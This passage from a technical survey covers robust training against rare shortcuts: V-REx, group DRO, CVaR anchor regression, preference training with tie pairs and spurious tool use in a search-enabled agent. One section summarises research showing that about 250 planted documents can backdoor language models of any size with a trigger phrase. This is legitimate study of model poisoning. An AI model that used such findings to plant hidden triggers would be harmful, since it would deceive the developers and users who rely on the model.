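None of these experiments contains a rare shortcut, but case B of the worked example shows what V-REx would do with one. In that case, the true predictor had a loss of 3.0 on the 1% of examples that were carriers and 0.1 on the rest, while the spurious predictor had a loss of 0.2 on every example. We can divide the data into ten environments of equal size.

If the carriers are spread evenly, the true predictor has a loss of 0.129 in every environment. The variance of the losses across environments is then zero for both predictors, and V-REx selects the true one at any $\beta$. If all the carriers are in one environment, the true predictor's loss is 0.39 there and 0.1 in each of the other nine. V-REx then selects the spurious predictor once $\beta$ exceeds about 94, and group DRO over environments selects it without any such threshold. A penalty on unequal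 losses can therefore favor a rare shortcut, because the shortcut can make a network's losses more equal across environments.

V-REx has the same trouble with noise that varies between environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't distinguish noise from underfitting and can force a model to predict equally badly in every environment. In their simulated tasks with varying noise, IRM succeeded and V-REx performed poorly.

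### Separating shift from noise

Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, an October 2026 preprint, addresses the noise problem for regression, where the task is to predict a number $Y$ from features $X$. The prediction is $X^\top b$ with coefficients $b$, and the residual is $Y - X^\top b$. With the squared loss, an environment's average loss splits into two parts:

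$$R_e(b) = \mu_e(b)^2 + \sigma_e^2(b) .$$

The mean residual $\mu_e$ measures how far the predictions in environment $e$ are off in one direction. The variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the residuals around that mean is mostly noise. Suppose one environment has a mean residual of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean residual of 0 and a variance of 4. Their losses are 2 and 4, so CVaR and group DRO on the total loss give more weight to the second, even though its predictions are right on average.

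*Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced in 2021, penalizes only the first part:

$$J_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma \sum_e w_e\, \mu_e(b)^2 .$$

$w_e$ is environment $e$'s share of the data, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary least squares. The "anchor" is the variable that records where each example came from, such as the hospital. Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their CVaR across environments:

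$$J_{\text{CVaR-anchor}} = \sum_e w_e\, \sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha\!\left(\mu_e(b)^2\right) .$$

The noise term stays an average over all the data, so an environment doesn't get extra weight merely for being noisy.

### The guarantee

Londschien proves that, in a linear model, this objective equals the highest expected squared error of the coefficients $b$ over a certain set of shifts. The model assumes that the features, the outcome and any hidden variables follow linear equations, and that each environment adds a fixed shift to them. The noise may be larger in some environments than in others but must average zero in each.

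In a linear model, a shift $v$ changes the residual by $r^\top v$, where $r$ depends only on $b$. The expected squared error is therefore the average noise plus $(r^\top v)^2$. The maximum of $(r^\top v)^2$ over the shifts in the set equals $\gamma$ times the CVaR of the squared mean residuals.

For ordinary anchor regression, the set of shifts is an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the average squared shifts in training. Raising $\gamma$ expands it in every direction. The CVaR version has a larger set at the same $\gamma$. When $\alpha$ is no larger than the rarest environment's share, this set consists of the training shifts, their mirror images and all weighted averages of these, scaled by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Even at $\gamma = 1$, it includes every training shift, however rare.

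The guarantee combines each shift with the *average* noise, so it doesn't limit the loss in an environment that is itself very noisy. It also covers shifts only in the combinations that the training environments provide. If the one environment with a photographer's stamp also had a higher outcome, the guarantee covers joint shifts of stamp and outcome, but not necessarily a shift of the stamp alone. A shift of the stamp alone would serve the same purpose as the missing photograph of somebody else against a pink background.

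### A penalty of 10 or a penalty of 1

Londschien's first example has two features that reflect hidden causes of the outcome but don't affect it themselves. Two common environments make up 90% of the data and shift the first feature by 1 in either direction. Two rare ones make up the other 10% and shift the second feature by 3 in either direction. The outcome's noise variance is 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones.

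The average squared shift is $0.9 \times 1^2 = 0.9$ for the first feature and $0.1 \times 3^2 = 0.9$ for the second. Ordinary anchor regression therefore protects against a circle of shifts with radius $\sqrt{0.9\,\gamma}$. It needs $\gamma \ge 10$ to reach the rare shift of 3, and the circle then also extends to 3 along the first feature, which never moved by more than 1. The CVaR version with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$ protects against a diamond with corners at the four training shifts.

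Working out the expected losses from these equations gives the following.

| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO on total loss | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Minimax regret | 3.34 | 2.59 |
| Ignoring both features | 4.00 | 3.00 |

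Group DRO puts about 91% of its weight on the common environments, slightly more than their share of the data, because their noise makes up for their smaller shifts. It does not help the rare environments. CVaR anchor regression does better than ordinary anchor regression with $\gamma = 10$ in both kinds of environment, and no value of $\gamma$ would bring the ordinary version below 2.69 in the rare ones.

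*Minimax regret* is an alternative that compares each environment's loss with the lowest loss any predictor could have there, and minimizes the largest gap. This removes the noise in the outcome and works well in this example. Londschien objects that it can't remove noise in the features, because the amount of that noise in the residual depends on the coefficients.

The last row shows that anchor regression isn't a method for selecting true predictors. Neither feature causes the outcome, yet ignoring both gives a higher loss in every environment than either anchor method. Anchor regression keeps a spurious feature as long as using it doesn't raise the loss too much under the shifts the method protects against.

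The CVaR version also has no advantage when the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian. It then gives the same coefficients as ordinary anchor regression with a larger penalty, but estimates them less precisely. It helps when most environments are alike and a few are very different from the rest.

### How a small environment enters the tail

On real data, one has to estimate each mean residual from the $n_e$ examples in that environment, and the square of the estimate is too high on average:

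$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\mu_e^2\big] = \mu_e^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_e} .$$

If the residual variance is 1, an environment with ten examples and no shift has an expected squared mean residual of 0.1. The expected value is only 0.091 for an environment with 1,000 examples and a true mean residual of 0.3. The small environment therefore looks more shifted on average.

CVaR makes this worse by selecting the highest estimates. If there are many environments of ten examples each and none has a shift, the worst tenth will have an average squared mean of about 0.44 by chance. One can subtract an estimate of $\sigma_e^2/n_e$, but the objective is then no longer convex, and selecting the highest estimates still adds some bias. In Londschien's simulations, lowering $\alpha$ reliably reduced the loss only with about 1,000 or more training examples. With fewer, it could raise the loss in one of the three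 simulations.

For a rare shortcut, the size of the environment matters even more than it does under group DRO. Suppose that, in a dataset of 1,000 examples, three carriers have residuals of 3 and all other residuals are zero. In least squares, the carriers contribute $27/1{,}000 = 0.027$ to the objective. If they are in an environment of ten, the mean residual there is 0.9. With $\gamma = 1$ and a small enough $\alpha$, they contribute 0.83, about 31 times as much as in least squares, and the model can remove this entire contribution by using the stamp. If they are in an environment of 100, the mean residual is 0.09 and they contribute 0.034, about 1.3 times as much as in least squares. For the same environment of 100, group DRO would give them ten times the weight they have in least squares.

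Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean, so this objective also gives less extra weight to randomly mislabelled examples than CVaR on examples does. Examples that carry a rare shortcut share a label, so their residuals probably point in the same direction and don't cancel.

### Taxi fares and a small neural network

Londschien tested the method on yellow taxi trips in New York City. The task was to predict the logarithm of the total amount paid from the trip's distance, duration, time and payment details. Each pickup zone was an environment. The training data were about 6 million trips from 261 zones in July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from 235 zones in April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

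Lowering $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ together reduced the average loss in the worst 10% of zones while leaving the mean loss about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted decision trees and a neural network with three hidden layers of 64 units. But the comparison matches models by their mean loss in April 2020, which nobody could have known when choosing settings in July 2019.

Londschien adapted the method for the network by training it on the ordinary squared error for five passes and then on the CVaR anchor loss for another 25. Every batch contained 32 trips from each of the 261 zones, because a random batch would contain too few trips from small zones to estimate their mean residuals. Londschien also subtracted the estimated bias and reported the median of three runs.

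The guarantee holds for linear models with labelled environments, so it doesn't cover this network. Londschien says that nonlinear models need a separate analysis. The taxi experiment also doesn't test the interpolation problem, since a network with roughly 10,000 parameters can't memorize over 5 million trips. In a network that fits every training example, all the mean residuals would be close to zero, and the penalty would provide as little training signal as group DRO did on CelebA. The preprint includes no classification experiments and no experiments with a planted rare feature.

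## Language models trained on text and preferences

Language models can also learn a feature from very few examples, and the number they need seems to depend little on how much other text they are trained on. Training on human preferences, which usually comes later, adds common shortcuts such as a bias towards long answers. The remedies for those shortcuts show when it is safe to put extra weight on the worst losses.

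### A near-constant number of planted documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch on text that included a few planted documents linking a particular phrase to an abnormal response. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally trained on proportionally more text. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to produce the response, but 100 were not.

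The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the data for the smallest model, which was trained on the usual amount of text for its size, and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect stayed about the same even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many planted examples the model needed.

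In the linear analysis of planted image patterns, the share of examples that contain the pattern matters unless the clean examples don't vary at all in the planted feature. A phrase that appears only in the planted examples nearly meets this condition, which may be why adding clean text did so little to dilute its effect.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the planted behaviors as simple and low-stakes. More complex behaviors may need more examples, and nobody tested whether the planted ones would survive realistic safety training. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behavior, whereas further training did not weaken the planted image patterns. The documents were also designed to have a consistent effect. An accidental feature would usually be less consistent, so a model would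 probably need more examples to learn it.

All of these models used ordinary training. At $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR could give each planted document 2.5 times its usual weight, so 100 documents in the tail would have the same total weight as 250. But the extra weight may not be enough to produce the effect. When Souly and colleagues concentrated the planted examples in fewer training steps, it took more examples to produce the effect. They suspect that a model has to be trained on such examples in a certain number of separate steps, and extra weight doesn't add steps.

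### How preference training learns a shortcut

In preference training, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a language model on these pairs with the same log loss as a two-class classifier, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$. The margin $z$ is a constant $\beta$ times how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred response and away from the other.

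In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model whose margin is a weighted sum of feature differences between the two responses. Some features are causal, meaning they determine how good a response is, and the rest are spurious. They assume that changing only the spurious features would never change an annotator's choice, and that margins stay small. They find that the model generally gives weight to spurious features, even with unlimited data.

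The case of one causal feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$ shows how this happens. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be the average differences between preferred and rejected responses, and let $M_{cc}$, $M_{ss}$ and $M_{cs}$ be the average squares and product of those differences. The weight that training adds to the spurious feature is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{M_{cc}\,\mu_s - M_{cs}\,\mu_c}{M_{cc}M_{ss} - M_{cs}^2} .$$

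The first term in the numerator is the *mean bias*. If preferred responses are longer on average, the model learns to favor length. The second term is *leakage* through the correlation between the two features.

Suppose the causal feature is accuracy and the spurious one is length, with $\mu_c = 0.1$, $M_{cc} = M_{ss} = 1$, $M_{cs} = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Average difference in length | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
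|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.27 | −0.13 |

In the middle row the two terms cancel. Preferred responses are longer there by exactly as much as their greater accuracy predicts, so length adds no information. Moya and colleagues allow for such exceptions by calling the weight "generically" nonzero, but this one matters because it arises under a widely used model. If choice probabilities are a logistic function of a weighted sum of the causal features, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the spurious weight at the optimum is exactly zero in this simplified setting. A correlation between length and accuracy is therefore not enough to cause the problem. Length also has to predict something about the choices that the model's causal features leave unexplained, just as the planted image pattern gained weight only from the error that the true features left. Real models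 probably meet this condition often, because they represent length easily but accuracy imperfectly.

The bottom row is relevant to *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a method for updating a model's factual knowledge. It cancels the average difference in style between preferred and rejected responses, but according to the paper, leakage remains when facts and style are correlated. In the example, removing the average difference makes the model favor shorter responses instead of having no length preference. The method relies on limiting how far training moves the model and does not guarantee where longer training would end.

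The same formula gives a striking result for a rare shortcut. Suppose a phrase appears in a small share $\gamma$ of the pairs, always in the preferred response, and is unrelated to accuracy. Then $\mu_s$ and $M_{ss}$ both equal $\gamma$, and $M_{cs}$ equals $\gamma\mu_c$. For small $\gamma$, the weight on the phrase is about

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\left(1 - \frac{\mu_c^2}{M_{cc}}\right) ,$$

which doesn't depend on $\gamma$ at all. The approximation is rough, because these margins would not be small. With the exact loss, the model could always do slightly better by increasing the weight, since nothing in the data contradicts the phrase. How far a real model goes would depend on how long it trains and how often it meets the phrase.

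### Pairs with no better response

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training*, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in their spurious features. They choose the "preferred" response in each pair at random and leave the loss function unchanged. Because the labels are random, the average loss is lowest when the model favors neither response. If the spurious feature is length, for example, a margin of 2 in favor of the longer response gives a loss of 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it doesn't, or 1.13 on average. A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.69 with either label.

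A tie has no difference in accuracy, so it puts no direct pressure on the weight for accuracy. In the top row of the table, suppose that ties make up a quarter of the training pairs and their differences in length are as large as in the ordinary pairs. The weight on length then falls from 0.13 to 0.09, and the weight on accuracy rises from 0.13 to 0.15. Larger differences help more. Let $p$ be the share of ordinary pairs, and let $M$ and $T$ be the average squared spurious difference in the ordinary pairs and the ties. When these differences are equally large for every spurious feature, the theory limits what remains of the spurious weight to a fraction

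$$\frac{pM}{pM + (1-p)T} .$$

When a quarter are ties and $T = 5M$, the reduction is at most 37.5%. In linear simulations with $T = 5M$, the measured reduction followed the formula closely as the share of ties varied.

A small neural network behaved similarly, even though the researchers had scrambled its inputs so that causal and spurious features were no longer separate. When they reversed the spurious correlation in the test data, its accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and adding ordinary training pairs didn't help. Accuracy rose to about 70% when a quarter of the training pairs were ties and there was enough data.

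They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, to choose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and similar details were correlated with quality in training but did not affect it. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Test data | Ordinary pairs | With ties |
|---|---|---|
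| Same correlation as in training | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| No correlation | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| Reversed correlation | 64.2 | 86.7 |

After training with ties, the model did better on the reversed data than on data with no correlation. If it still relied on the spurious details, it would have done worse on the reversed data. Perhaps the test sets differ in difficulty, or training made the model slightly biased against those details. The experiment also used only one small model, synthetic hotels, and ties that the researchers selected for their large spurious differences.

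Ties can provide counterexamples to a rare shortcut, which no reweighting method can do. If a phrase appears in only three ordinary pairs, always in the preferred response, the data contain no counterexample to reweight. Adding 30 balanced ties in which one response has the phrase would put it in the preferred response in about 18 of 33 pairs, making it nearly useless as a predictor.

Ties can only counter a spurious phrase if some of them contain it. Suppose three of 10,000 ordinary pairs contain the phrase, and it occurs at the same rate in 3,333 ties. The chance that no tie contains it is then 37%. A varied collection of ties can work against a common shortcut that nobody has identified, because the responses in many ties will happen to differ in it. For a rare shortcut, someone has to know which phrase to look for, or the ties have to include it by chance.

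A more basic objection is that the labels themselves may follow the spurious feature. If annotators choose whichever answer looks better at a glance, a model that learns to favour good appearance is fitting the labels correctly. If the same annotators also decide which responses are equal, they will pick pairs that look equally good, and training on those ties won't discourage the model from relying on appearance. Tie training could still help if more careful judges chose the ties, since two responses that are equal on close inspection may differ at first glance. It would then reduce the model's reliance on first impressions, but not on mistakes that careful judges also make. Having careful judges choose the ties would also take much less of their time than having them relabel all the preference data.

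### Selecting the ties with the highest loss

Training on many ties has little effect because the model is already nearly indifferent between the two responses. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on ordinary pairs, then select the candidate ties on which it has the largest absolute margins. They train a new model on these ties and the ordinary pairs.

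A tie's loss, averaged over its two possible labels, rises with the size of the margin, from 0.69 at a margin of zero to 1.13 at 2 and 2.02 at 4. Keeping the ties with the largest margins therefore keeps those with the highest losses, which makes this a tail-focused method. If the ties are genuine, a high loss has only one cause, unlike in the ordinary examples CVaR is used on. A model that strongly favors one of two equally good responses must be using something spurious.

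The method needed far fewer ties than random selection in each experiment. In the linear simulation, 100 selected ties raised accuracy on reversed data as much as about 300 random ones. The next table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on reversed data after training with 500 ties.

| Task | Random ties | Largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a hotel | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Choosing the safe response, with emojis as the shortcut | 59.3 | 68.4 |

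A more compute-intensive method estimates how much each tie would reduce reliance on the shortcut, allowing for ties that occasionally increase it. This method did about as well as the simple ranking on hotels and worse on emojis.

Ranking by margin might also help with a rare shortcut that the first model has learned. If the shortcut is a phrase that appears in three of 3,000 candidate ties, a random selection of 300 has only a 27% chance of including any of the three. The ranking would include all three if the model relied on the phrase enough to put their margins in the top tenth. The experiments don't test this, because their shortcuts appear in most of the training data.

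The pool may also contain pairs that aren't ties because one response is clearly better. A model that recognizes quality would have a large margin on these pairs, so the method would select them first and train the model to ignore quality. The loss can't distinguish these outliers from useful ties. The researchers mostly avoided this problem by creating each tie through a known change, such as removing the emojis from a response. They say that constructing reliable ties from natural preference data remains an open problem.

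### An agent that searches because of a tag

The best training method also depends on the task. On tasks with spurious correlations, DPO can be relatively robust in mathematical reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, does better in complex tasks that depend heavily on context. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a shortcut can affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer without making the answer wrong.

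Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, gave a 7-billion-parameter language model access to web search and a Python interpreter. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, where search is useful, and 500 math questions, where Python is useful. The reward depended only on the final answer. In separate runs, each with a different irrelevant cue, they added the cue to every factual question. One cue was a tag resembling a web index entry, and another was an instruction to put the answer in a certain format.

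To test whether a cue had become a shortcut, they compared how often the trained model called the search tool on the same mathematical questions with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the web tag raised the rate from 0.9% to 40.1%. On DeepMath, the source of the mathematical training questions, it raised the rate from 2.7% to 22.6%. The formatting instruction raised the rate by 9.5 percentage points on GSM8K and 21.7 on DeepMath. When the model was trained without a cue, adding one at test time changed the rate by less than two points.

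Adding cues that suggested programming to the math questions had no comparable effect on Python use. The researchers argue that shortcuts form only around a tool the model has learned to use well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on math questions hardly changed. The meaning of the cue also seems to matter, because programming cues attached to factual questions raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. Both conclusions rest on two tools and one training run per condition.

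Counterexamples made a large difference. The researchers varied how often the formatting instruction appeared with factual questions rather than mathematical ones.

| Cues on factual questions | Increase in search on DeepMath | Increase in search on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

If the threshold lies between 70% and 80%, a modest reweighting might be enough. Giving each counterexample about 1.7 times its normal weight would make the 80% data as balanced as the 70% data. At 90% the factor would be about 3.9, and at 100% there would be no counterexamples to reweight.

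However, a tail-focused objective might not select those counterexamples. With the web tag, the model searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the tag. Most of the unnecessary searches therefore did not lower its reward, and an objective focused on low rewards would not select them. The formatting instruction coincided with a larger drop in accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6%, so whether the objective misses the counterexamples depends on the cue.

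The method that worked scored each decision to call a tool. A second language model judged whether the call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by half the value of a correct answer. The cue then increased searches by at most 0.2 points on DeepMath and 0.3 on GSM8K, with little or no loss of accuracy in most comparisons. The method requires a judge that can recognize unnecessary calls, which is easier for a web search on an arithmetic problem than for many real tasks.

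### CVaR on topics and preference pairs

CVaR is difficult to apply to text because some text is hard for any model to predict. A garbled web page can have a higher loss than a well-written article even after a model has learned everything useful in both. Oren and colleagues (2019) applied CVaR to topics instead of individual documents and subtracted a baseline loss, so that noisy text would not dominate training.

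Suppose a model has an average loss of 4.6 on noisy forum posts and 3.6 on restaurant reviews, while a simple baseline model has losses of 5.5 and 4.0. CVaR on the raw losses gives more weight to the forum posts. Subtracting the baseline's losses first gives more weight to the reviews, because the model has improved on the baseline by only 0.4 on the reviews, compared with 0.9 on the forum posts.

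Averaging over a topic should also dilute a rare shortcut, as averaging over a group does in group DRO, unless the topic is small. The baseline may help further, but only if the documents with the shortcut are hard for the simple model as well as the larger one.

Preference pairs need a similar correction. The lowest achievable average loss is 0.20 when 95% of annotators would choose the same response, and 0.67 when only 60% would. CVaR on individual pairs would therefore concentrate on comparisons where people disagree, along with mislabelled ones. A rare phrase that happened to match the recorded choices on those pairs would gain influence, as the rare shortcut does in case B of the worked example.

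Adding ties would make this worse. When each tie appears with both labels, its average loss can't fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If ties make up a quarter of the data and $\alpha$ is 0.25 or less, CVaR can't fall below $\ln 2$ either. A model that assigns probability 1/2 to each response in every pair already achieves that value, so minimizing CVaR wouldn't require it to learn any preferences. Group DRO with the ties as a separate group has the same problem.

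Subtracting 0.69 from each tie's average loss would leave zero when the model is indifferent and a positive value when it relies on a spurious difference. Extra weight on the ties with the highest remaining loss would then discourage the model from relying on such differences. For ordinary pairs, estimating how much of the loss comes from annotator disagreement would require several annotators' choices on each pair.
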